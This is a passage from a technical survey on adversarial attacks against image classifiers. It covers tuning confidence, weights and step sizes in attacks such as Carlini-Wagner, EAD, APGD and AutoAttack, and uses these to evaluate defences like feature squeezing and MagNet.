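| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

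An evaluator who stopped at κ = 10 with the Carlini-Wagner attack would have found the MNIST detector perfect. At κ = 40, the attack's success rate was 87%. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%, so chance can't explain the rise. Differences of a few points between the two attacks could be due to chance. Sharma and Chen write that EAD did better in every case, but at κ = 50 on CIFAR-10 it succeeded on two fewer images.

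The 1-bit squeezer probably accounts for part of EAD's large advantage on MNIST at low κ. It removes any change to a black pixel that doesn't raise the pixel above 0.5. At κ = 10, the largest change in an EAD image averaged 0.88, compared with 0.57 for Carlini-Wagner, so more of EAD's changes would have survived.

Sharma and Chen also ran targeted attacks. At κ = 40, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack made the classifier assign its least likely class to all 100 MNIST images without being detected, while the untargeted version succeeded on 87%. A targeted success is also a misclassification, so if each image is scored by the most successful attack on it, none of the 100 is robust, though the targeted attack changed the images by a mean L2 distance of 5.7.

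### MagNet's detector and reformer

The second defence, MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017), uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Meng and Chen trained them only on ordinary images, so they reconstruct those well and unfamiliar images badly. MagNet's detector rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction, and its reformer gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original.

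On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added two detectors that compare the classifier's predictions on the image and on its reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does. They had noticed that the two softmax outputs are indistinguishable when the classifier is confident, so they first divided the logits by a "temperature" of 10 or 40. In the last row of the two-class example, a temperature of 40 turns leads of 40 and 28 logits into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.67, which a detector can tell apart.

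Meng and Chen also swept κ, from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, using the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. MagNet rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of the adversarial images at every κ on MNIST and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. This evaluation was more careful than the one for feature squeezing, but Meng and Chen acknowledged that the good results might mean only that the available attacks were too weak.

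### Adding β to the sweep

Lu and colleagues covered the same ranges of κ in steps of 5, but also ran EAD with four values of β and both decision rules. They made the adversarial images on the undefended classifier, starting from 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 10% of MNIST images at its best κ, while EAD with β = 0.1 succeeded on 90.2%. On CIFAR-10, the best rates were 52% for Carlini-Wagner and 79.8% for EAD.

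EAD with β = 0 has the Carlini-Wagner objective, so Meng and Chen's sweep had varied κ only at β = 0. MagNet looked strong there for every κ, and a finer sweep of κ would not have revealed the problem.

Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the MNIST version. They added the two prediction-comparing detectors, widened the autoencoders' layers from 3 filters to 256, or did both. These are EAD's success rates at the best κ for each combination:

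| β | Decision rule | Default | Extra detectors | 256 filters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | elastic-net | 46.2% | 7.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.01 | elastic-net | 87.8% | 34.0% | 90.1% | 39.5% |
| 0.05 | elastic-net | 90.1% | 51.6% | 93.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | elastic-net | 90.2% | 55.6% | 94.3% | 65.1% |
| 0.001 | L1 | 70.2% | 18.9% | 72.9% | 14.1% |
| 0.01 | L1 | 84.5% | 38.8% | 92.6% | 49.5% |
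| 0.05 | L1 | 80.5% | 48.8% | 90.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.1 | L1 | 83.8% | 51.0% | 92.1% | 66.3% |

For the version with both changes, the attack's success rate ranges from 1.9% to 66.3% depending on β and the decision rule, even after a full sweep of κ in each row. Success was still rising at β = 0.1, the largest value tested, so 66.3% may not be the maximum. When the best result lies at the edge of the tested range, an evaluator should extend the range and rerun the attack.

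Widening MagNet's layers (the 256-filter column) made it more resistant to the Carlini-Wagner attack on both datasets, so a developer testing with that attack alone would have adopted the change. But the success rate of the best EAD configuration rose from 90.2% to 94.3% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

These percentages were measured on a weaker MagNet than the original. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy because they could not reproduce the published performance, even with Meng's help on the training procedure. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on up to 10% of MNIST images against their copy but on fewer than 1% against the original. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52% and under 20%. The comparison between attacks is still fair because both faced the same copy, but it is unknown whether EAD would have reached 90% against the original networks.

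### Whether concentrated changes explain the result

Lu and colleagues attribute EAD's success to β, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. Later evidence makes it less likely that concentration helps in general. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three L1 attacks other than EAD at a fixed L1 radius while capping the change to any single colour value. They tested 18 combinations of attack and ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. In every combination, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, and the median was 97%. The largest change in a typical successful image fell by about 80%.

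L1 attacks on an ordinary classifier mostly succeed without large changes to individual pixels. Results varied more on adversarially trained models. On two such models trained for the L∞ norm, every cap reduced the success of one of the attacks by more than 5%.

MagNet adds a detector and a reformer, which Shirian and colleagues did not test. EAD's concentrated perturbations may have helped it because autoencoders handle a few large changes worse than many small ones, but Lu's sweep does not isolate that effect. Switching from Carlini-Wagner to EAD also changed the optimiser and raised the mean L2 distance of the successful MNIST images from 1.48 to 2.80. The larger distance can't be the whole explanation, since the Carlini-Wagner attack also produces larger perturbations at higher κ, yet it never got past MagNet on more than 10% of MNIST images. Seven of the eight L1 distances that Lu and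 colleagues print for EAD on MNIST are smaller than the matching L2 distances, which is impossible, so the printed L1 distances cannot help explain why EAD succeeded.

### Why success peaks at middling confidence

MagNet's reformer can repair a low-confidence adversarial image because it lies close to the original, and the detector rejects a high-confidence one because it lies far from the training data. Meng and Chen called the confidence levels in between a window of opportunity for the attacker. They saw accuracy dip there on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where they thought the defence was strong enough to prevent it. Lu and colleagues found the dip on MNIST too, at κ between 10 and 20.

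Each image has its own window. Suppose an attack is run on five images at κ = 0, 5, 10 and so on:

| Image | Survives the reformer from κ = | Detector rejects from κ = | Attack succeeds at κ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5, 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10, 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 15, 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 20, 25 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | never |

The success rate is 40% at κ = 10, 15 and 20, and zero at κ = 0 and at κ = 30 or above. An evaluator who tried only κ = 0 and κ = 30 would find no weakness. Yet the attack succeeds on four of the five images at some κ, so the per-input success rate is 80%, twice the best rate at any single value. Lu and colleagues report rates for the best single κ, so their per-input rates would be at least as high.

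Against feature squeezing, attack success kept rising with κ in Sharma and Chen's sweep, because the detector compares predictions and doesn't measure how far the image has moved. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of detector they face should raise κ in steps small enough to catch a narrow peak in success, and continue until success falls or the attack can no longer reach the required margin.

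### Whether the threat model allows the larger perturbations

A higher κ raises the success rate partly by allowing larger changes to the image. Between κ = 10 and κ = 40, the mean L2 distance of the Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST rose by 83%. On CIFAR-10 it grew tenfold between κ = 10 and κ = 70. If a defence is claimed to be robust only within some radius, images outside that radius don't refute that claim.

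Xu and colleagues raised this objection to an adaptive attack on their detector. They point out that an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can force any label by making the image unrecognisable. In their own test on MNIST, the adaptive attack succeeded on 68% of images without a limit, but on only 1% when they clipped every pixel's change to 0.3, a common L∞ radius for MNIST.

The objection also applies to Sharma and Chen's MNIST results. The largest pixel change in their Carlini-Wagner images averaged 0.57 at κ = 10 and 0.83 at κ = 40, so the sweep is weak evidence about robustness at an L∞ radius of 0.3. The 1-bit squeezer is well suited to that radius because most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't move a pixel across the 0.5 threshold if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

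But Xu and colleagues had not limited their original evaluation to that radius. The Carlini-Wagner L2 images they counted as detected had a mean largest change of 0.66 and a mean L2 distance of 2.87 when the target was the next class. EAD at κ = 20 got past the detector on 80% of images at a mean L2 distance of 2.77. If the Carlini-Wagner images were a fair test, it is hard to exclude the EAD images as too distorted in L2.

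The 1% figure may also be too favourable to the defence, because Xu and colleagues seem to have run the attack without a limit and clipped the perturbations afterwards. Clipping discards part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate elsewhere. Shirian and colleagues compared this approach with enforcing the cap throughout the attack, on a CIFAR-10 classifier without a detector. One attack's success rate was 3.8% with clipping afterwards and 91.9% with the cap enforced throughout. For another attack, the rates were 46.7% and 92.2%. These figures can't be applied to feature squeezing, but a fair test at radius 0.3 would have to enforce the limit from the first step.

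Sharma and Chen recommend testing defences with the largest distortion at which an image still looks like the original, which the evaluator has to judge by eye. They also ran an iterative gradient attack and raised its radius until it succeeded. On MNIST, the largest change to any pixel then averaged 0.90, and the digits were visibly damaged. Raising the radius changes what the evaluation measures, so it is not tuning. A cleaner procedure is to fix the radius first, then sweep κ and count only the successes within that radius. Readers cannot make that count from the averages in the published tables.

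A similar dispute arose over the MNIST model that Madry and colleagues trained on PGD examples and opened to public attack. Their challenge limited each pixel's change to 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), Sharma and Chen dropped this limit and reported that EAD produced transferable images with high L∞ distances but little visible distortion. This is a good argument against using L∞ alone to measure what people notice, but it does not refute a claim of robustness at 0.3. Such models are also fairly easy to attack outside their training radius. Xu and colleagues found that one trained in the same way kept only 14.84% accuracy when the radius rose from 0.3 to 0.4.

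### Choosing κ without seeing the defence

Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who is completely unaware of MagNet can defeat it. They made their images without using the defence, but they chose the best κ, β and decision rule by looking at how MagNet responded. The 90.2% on MNIST is the highest of 72 EAD configurations. An attacker unaware of MagNet would have to choose one configuration without seeing those responses, and would have no obvious reason to raise κ above zero.

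A wrong guess about the hyperparameters hurts the attacker more against MagNet than against feature squeezing. An attacker who only suspects a defence could choose a very high κ, which works well against feature squeezing but falls in the range where MagNet's detector is effective. The choice of β also matters, as the drop from 66.3% to 1.9% for the strengthened version shows. Against the default version, κ = 15 was best for most values of β on both datasets. An attacker might learn this by practising on their own implementation of MagNet, but they would then know the defence's design and no longer be oblivious.

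Whether the selection is a flaw depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on robust accuracy should count every successful attack, however they chose the settings. An evaluator making a claim about oblivious attackers should fix the configuration before testing the defence, or report success at every κ so that readers can see how well an attacker would do with a poor guess.

### Adaptive attacks on the same defences

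He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it works. Their attack follows gradients through two copies of the classifier, one given the image and the other its smoothed version. Rounding pixels to fewer levels leaves no useful gradient, so they restarted the attack from random points and kept only images whose full detection score, including the rounded copy, fell below the threshold. The attack succeeded on every image, at a mean L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

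On CIFAR-10, knowing the defence appears to have greatly reduced the distortion. Sharma and Chen's sweep reached 96% only at a mean L2 distance of 1.42, although the two groups faced somewhat different versions of the detector. On MNIST the comparison is reversed. He and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3076 from an earlier version of the defence, about a hundred times looser than the later 0.0029. In the two-class example, the wrong class must lead by 1.7 logits after squeezing under the looser threshold and by 6.5 under the stricter one.

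Xu and colleagues reran the adaptive attack against the stricter detector, changing only the target threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images, at a mean L2 distance of 2.80. Sharma and Chen's EAD images, made without reference to the detector, had succeeded on 80% at a mean distance of 2.77, and on 97% at κ = 40. The samples differed and the averages cover only successes, so the distances are only roughly comparable. Still, an attack that uses the defence's design should not do worse than one that ignores it. The most likely explanation is that the adaptive attack's other parameters also needed to be retuned for the stricter threshold.

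He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the search was imperfect. Their attacks needed a mean L2 distance of 0.945 to defeat bit-depth reduction alone, but only 0.601 to defeat the combined detector, which includes the same bit-depth reduction. An image that passes the combined detector gets similar predictions with and without rounding, so it would usually defeat bit-depth reduction alone too. The attack on bit-depth reduction alone must therefore have missed many of these closer images.

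Meng and Chen tested MagNet by running the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero. They then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, so that the attacker would not know which one to target, and accuracy rose to about 81%. But they ran this attack only at κ = 0, arguing that higher values would be unfair because the experiment left out the detectors. An adversarial image made for one autoencoder has to transfer to another, and images made at κ = 0 tend to transfer poorly, so the 81% is weak evidence that random selection helps.

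Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet knowing its design but not its exact parameters, and reported that they defeated it with only slightly more distortion. That is enough to reject MagNet as a defence against an informed attacker. Lu's sweep matters mainly to someone who hopes to keep the defence secret, because some of the images it produced using only the undefended classifier also got past MagNet.

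## Attacks that set some of their own parameters

A sweep over κ, c or β can only find a weakness if each run in it optimises its loss properly. When the step size is too small or the run too short, the attack fails at every weight, and the evaluator concludes that the weights don't matter. The one-pixel classifier from earlier, whose margin is 2 − 40δ, shows how this happens. With κ = 0, 100 iterations of plain gradient descent give:

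| c | Final margin, step size 0.0001 | Final margin, step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.98, fails | 1.31, fails |
| 0.01 | 1.84, fails | about 0, succeeds |
| 0.1 | 0.42, fails | below 0, succeeds |

With the smaller step size, the attack fails at every c, even though c = 0.01 is already four times what this classifier requires. Sweeping κ would not help either, because κ has an effect only at the hinge, which none of the failed runs reaches. It makes sense to settle the step size, iterations and restarts before searching over the weights. Those three settings need another check afterwards, because in some attacks, such as EAD, changing the step size also changes the effective L1 weight.

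### What a wrong step size costs

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive PGD, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and a new attack of their own are to hyperparameter choices. They ran each attack on every test image and six models, five times with each of eight hyperparameter values, for 1,000 steps per run. They used the smallest perturbation from those 40 runs as the baseline for each image. They then removed parts of the search and recorded how much worse the attack did.

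Performance is measured by the median distance over the tested images for L2 attacks, where smaller is better, and by the model's accuracy at a fixed radius for L∞ attacks. A step size wrong by one order of magnitude made the Carlini-Wagner attack perform almost 50% worse. This probably means that the median distance was almost 50% larger, so a model with a baseline median of 1.0 would seem to have one of almost 1.5. Larger errors made the attack fail completely. PGD was less sensitive, but it also performed much worse when its steps were too small.

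Repetitions mattered more than the number of values tried. Using one value instead of eight made each attack only about 4% less effective, but also cutting the repetitions from five to one made the attacks 15% to 19% less effective. Using the same value for all six models made the Carlini-Wagner attack a further 16% less effective, so its step size is worth retuning for each defence.

Brendel's attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary towards it. Its one setting limits the length of each step, and a value wrong by two orders of magnitude changed performance by less than 15%. This result covers only L2 and L∞. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) later ran the same attack in L0 on an adversarially trained MNIST model. Keeping the best of 10 to 16 runs for each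 image gave a median distance of 8 pixels, while using one configuration for all images gave 152. Some of that gap comes from the extra runs, but it still shows that an attack can be insensitive to its settings in one norm and sensitive to them in another.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took the step size out of the search altogether. They point out that ordinary PGD keeps the same step size whether or not the loss is improving, and however many iterations it has left. Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a step of twice the radius and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these is true:

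- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss
- the last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the best loss has not improved since

After halving its step size, the attack resumes from the best point it has found. Each update also combines three quarters of the new movement with a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

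In a 100-iteration run of APGD, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the radius is 8/255, the first step size is 16/255. Suppose only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) increase the loss. APGD then halves the step size to 8/255 and returns to its best point. If 15 of the next 19 steps (79%) increase the loss, it keeps the step size at 8/255 until iteration 57. The checkpoints are set as fractions of the run, so a longer run spends more iterations on large exploratory steps. The user only has to choose the number of iterations.

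Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, on 37 with the Carlini-Wagner margin, and on 35 with a new loss called DLR. The average robust accuracies, next to those of the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest, were:

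| Loss | Strongest fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the average by more than four points, while the step-size rule lowered it by one or two. So once the step size is reasonable, the choice of loss seems to matter more than finely adjusting the steps.

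### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient almost vanishes when that probability is close to 1. The cat photograph from the beginning has logits of 7.1 for "cat" and 5.4 for "dog". If the only other class has a logit of 3.1, the probability of "cat" is 0.83 and the gradient is usable. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the probabilities of the other two classes fall below 10⁻⁷⁰. Single precision rounds them to zero, which makes the gradient zero too, so the attack never updates the image.

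The Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −(correct logit − largest other logit) ÷ (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the photograph, DLR is −1.7/4.0, or −0.425. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −170/400, which is the same value. DLR therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, unlike the earlier loss, where c had to rise from 0.0025 to 25 when a defence shrank its logits. DLR is positive only when the model's predicted label is wrong. It needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four, so it can't attack a two-class model without modification.

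The choice of loss can matter a lot. APGD reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues from 81.30% to 79.67% with cross-entropy, and to 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. The plain margin loss also avoids most failures like the one with cross-entropy, but on some models it did up to 21% worse than DLR, and it never did more than 5% better.

### AutoAttack's four members

Croce and Hein combined their two versions of APGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, the ensemble behind the RobustBench rankings. Its members are:

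- APGD with cross-entropy, run once
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run against each of the nine wrong classes that the model rates highest
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that approximates the decision boundary as flat near the current image, also run against nine classes
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries

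Each run of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks takes 100 iterations, and an image counts as broken if any attack in the ensemble breaks it. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the defence's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

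None of the four attacks would have been safe to use alone. For each attack, Croce and Hein found the model on which it fell furthest behind the best of the four. The gap was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for APGD with targeted DLR. One model kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against APGD with targeted DLR.

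### Attacks that do without a search for c

The binary search over c has to cover a very wide range because the best value varies greatly between images. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best c that the Carlini-Wagner search found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

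Their own attack, DDN, has no c because it never adds the distance to the loss. It keeps a working norm, which starts at 1, and scales every perturbation to exactly that L2 norm. In each iteration, it takes a gradient step of a set length on the cross-entropy. It then lowers the working norm by 5% if the current image already fools the classifier, or raises it by 5% if not, and rescales the perturbation to match. On the one-pixel classifier, where a change of 0.05 is enough, the working norm falls for about 60 iterations and then moves up and down around 0.05.

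On MNIST, DDN used 100 gradient computations to come within 5% of the mean distance that the full Carlini-Wagner search reached with 54,007. On ImageNet, 100 iterations of DDN gave smaller perturbations than the full search and took under 10 minutes for 1,000 images instead of more than 35 hours. DDN still missed some adversarial examples that other attacks found. On a model trained by Madry and colleagues, accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.5 was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 69.9% under a longer DDN run. Keeping the smallest perturbation for each image from these two attacks and a third lowered accuracy to 67.3%.

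DDN works only in L2. The FMN attack of Pintor and colleagues extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. FMN's perturbation may lie anywhere inside the working radius, and its loss is the logit margin instead of cross-entropy. FMN needs no starting radius. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient. On the one-pixel classifier that gives 2/40, or 0.05, which is exact because the classifier is linear. After the first success, FMN shrinks or widens the radius by a percentage that declines during the run.

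On an MNIST model from Madry and colleagues, FMN found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 1.23, compared with 4.22 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though Pintor and colleagues had tuned the latter separately for each image. FMN did slightly worse than DDN on a model trained for provable robustness, and they suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions near the original images held it back. The user still has to set FMN's step size, for which Pintor and colleagues tried starting values of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the L∞ case. Mura and colleagues later built HO-FMN, a search method that chooses such settings automatically.

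*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* keeps a weight like c but updates it during a single run. The attack, ALMA, treats "the label must be wrong" as a constraint and raises the weight on it while the image violates it. In the textbook form of this method, each update is

new weight = old weight + ρ × remaining violation

where ρ controls how fast the weight changes. For the one-pixel classifier, with the weight starting at zero, ρ = 0.001 and a full minimisation before each update, the weight goes through 0.0011, 0.0017, 0.0021 and 0.0023 and settles at 0.0025. That is the smallest sufficient c from the earlier formula, which the binary search needed nine separate attacks to approximate.

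In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), ALMA updates the weight after every gradient step, averaging the new value with the old one and keeping the result between fixed limits. It also raises ρ if it has found no adversarial example after a set number of iterations and the violation has not shrunk enough. It measures the violation with a variant of DLR, so one starting weight should suit models with very different logits.

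### Cheaper versions of AutoAttack

Two later attacks aim for results at least as good as AutoAttack's with less computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduced A³, which was tested on 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 defences. A³ adapts its starting search directions to the model under attack, whereas ordinary restarts use random ones. During the evaluation, it also drops images that look hard to break and uses their iterations on the rest. This is efficient, but every dropped image counts as robust, so A³ will overstate robust accuracy if a defence makes vulnerable images look hard to break.

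Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, let their attack leave the permitted region for part of the search. The attack runs in 30-step periods and halves its step size at the start of each. For the first ten steps of a period, the perturbation may exceed the radius by one step size. The limit then returns to the normal radius, except for a single step when the attack pulls the perturbation further in to help it escape a poor local optimum. With a radius of 8/255, the limit in the first period is 12/255 for the first ten steps, 4/255 at the 21st, and 8/255 for the rest. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true radius and tests that copy, so any success it reports is valid.

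Against 105 RobustBench models, this attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The differences in accuracy were small, at most 0.71 points among the 50 models with printed figures. For the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 73.59%, compared with 73.71% under AutoAttack. But luck doesn't explain all of the differences. Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on 18 images that only their attack had broken, and AutoAttack failed on ten of them in every run.

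Most of the attack's reduction in computation probably comes from features other than the relaxed radius, such as stopping at the first success and restarting only on images the model came close to misclassifying. When Pan and colleagues switched off the relaxation and left everything else unchanged, the attack still came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on all six models they tested.

### What "parameter-free" means

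Croce and Hein call their attacks parameter-free, and the descriptions of A³ and the constraint-relaxation attack use the same term. It means that the user has almost nothing to tune. The parameters still exist, and the developers chose their values:

| Attack | Adjusted during the run | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | step size | iterations, first step size, momentum, checkpoints, the 75% rule |
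| DDN | working norm, which replaces c | iterations, first norm, the 5% change, step-size schedule |
| FMN | working radius | iterations, step-size schedule, rate at which the radius changes |
| ALMA | weight on the wrong label | iterations, first step size, first weight and its limits, rule for raising ρ |
| Constraint relaxation | target class, limit on the perturbation | iterations, restarts, step-size schedule, length of each period |

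Fixed values are useful for comparing models because nobody can make a defence look better by choosing a weak configuration. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which used AutoAttack to measure robustness, cites the attack's fixed hyperparameters as one reason for its popularity. But fixed values, like any defaults, may not suit a new defence. APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models whose defences spoil the gradients, where the best step size was an extreme one, twice the radius. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein had to change AutoAttack by hand, averaging 20 gradients at each step, dropping FAB and cutting Square Attack to 1,000 iterations.

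A fixed value may also depend on another setting the user can change. Rony and colleagues chose DDN's 5% reduction because 100 reductions of that size are just enough to shrink a norm of 1 to the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold. After 20 reductions the working norm is still 0.36, while the median distance on their undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.13. Someone who cut the run to 20 iterations but kept the 5% would badly overstate that network's robustness.

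### Defences that needed their own attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, often one that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and the difficulty was deciding which ones to apply. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need tuning to each defence.

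One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image can make its predictions change abruptly, so the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the input and used it in 100 steps of PGD, which reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

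Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on a model with the same defence. The model's published robust accuracy was 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, mostly through the gradient-free Square Attack. FAB broke no images. AutoAttack refuted the published figure, but its own figure was probably still far too high, although the two groups may not have attacked the same network.

In other cases, no choice of weights would have made the original attack work, because lowering the loss did not reliably make the attack more successful. One detector adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. Ordinary minimum-norm attacks produced images that were too sensitive to noise, and PGD produced images that were too stable. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits match those of a real image from another class, which reduced accuracy to 17%, and to 0% once they also averaged over the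 noise. The problem resembles MagNet's, where only an intermediate κ worked, but matching a real image's logits gives a suitable level of confidence without a sweep.

Another defence combined four loss terms into a score for each class, and its developers had attacked all four together. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term strongly influenced the scores. They optimised that term alone, made the class scores match those of real images to get past the detector, and reduced accuracy to 1%. Dropping a term is the same as setting its weight to zero, which a sweep over positive weights would not include.

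The thirteen defences are good evidence that no fixed attack is enough, but they don't rule out automating the design of attacks. Later work on automated attack discovery, covered in the next section, tries to do this. Croce and Hein don't claim that AutoAttack replaces an adaptive attack. They propose it as the minimal test for any new defence, and it works well in that role because it takes no expertise to run and lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of their 49 deterministic models.

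### When to search the weights by hand

Any evaluation should start with a self-tuning attack. If the attack brings robust accuracy below the claimed figure, it disproves the claim without a search over weights.

If a robustness claim survives a self-tuning attack, that attack is enough when the model is deterministic, has usable gradients from the pixels to the logits, and has no detector, so that the attack only has to produce a wrong label within the stated radius. Extra iterations and restarts should also no longer lower the measured accuracy, and Square Attack should not do much better than the gradient-based attacks. Most adversarially trained image classifiers meet these conditions.

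The evaluator has to tune the weights in the attack's loss by hand when the attack must also evade a detector. κ needs manual tuning when the image must still fool the model after a transformation, or fool a different model, and the attack can't include that transformation or model in its loss. DDN and FMN are poor substitutes in this second case because they stop at the decision boundary, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does at κ = 0. If a defence is randomised, discontinuous or trained with an unusual loss, the evaluator should correct the attack's gradients or loss before tuning any weights.

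An evaluator who searches by hand can still use APGD to set the step size, since its rule works with any loss that has a usable gradient. Testing five values of κ, five detector weights and four step sizes would require 100 configurations. Using APGD to set the step size reduces that to 25.

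## Choosing a search method and a rule for picking the winner

An evaluator with 25 configurations can run them all. Most attacks have too many settings for that, since five values for each of four settings already make 625 configurations. The evaluator then has to decide which settings to vary and over what ranges, how to choose the configurations to try, and what score to use to pick the winner.

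### Settings, ranges and scales

The settings worth searching are those that the attack doesn't adjust itself and that might matter against the defence. If the defence has a detector, κ is one of them. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which proposes a new detector, runs the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, "following the default setting". It also runs PGD and APGD, which keep raising the loss after the label has changed and so tend to produce very confident images. The evaluation therefore leaves middling confidences, where MagNet was weakest, largely untested. The new detector may well detect images at those confidences, but these attacks provide little evidence that it does.

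The search should use a logarithmic scale for c, β and the step size, because useful values can differ by several orders of magnitude. HO-FMN, the search by Mura and colleagues, allows step sizes from 8/255 (about 0.03) to 10. The winning step size was below 0.1 on seven of their nine CIFAR-10 models. Uniform sampling from that range would put only 0.7% of draws below 0.1, and 32 draws would have an 80% chance of including none. On a logarithmic scale, about six of the 32 would fall below 0.1. For κ, it works well to space values evenly between zero and the largest margin the attack can reach.

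### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Suppose an attack has two settings, a step size s between 0.001 and 1 and a momentum m between 0 and 0.9. The median distance it finds, in units of 1/255, is

median distance = 12 + 4(log₁₀ s + 1.5)² + 2(m − 0.4)²

The smallest possible median is 12, at a step size of 0.032 and a momentum of 0.4. The evaluator doesn't know the formula and can do at most 16 runs.

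A grid search might try step sizes of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with momentums of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Its best result is 13.02, because the 16 runs cover only four step sizes and the best value lies halfway between two of them. If the best step size had happened to be 0.01, the grid would have done better, reaching 12.02.

A random search draws new values for both settings in each run, so it tries 16 different step sizes. Half of these searches would find a median of 12.10 or less. This hardly depends on where the best values lie, as long as they are not near the edge of the range.

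Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run. If the evaluator had guessed that the formula was quadratic in log₁₀ s and in m, with no interaction, five well-placed runs would have determined its five coefficients, and the sixth could have tested the minimum. Nobody knows the formula for a real attack, so the usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes, roughly, that similar settings give similar results. It predicts a score for each untried configuration and gives an uncertainty for that prediction.

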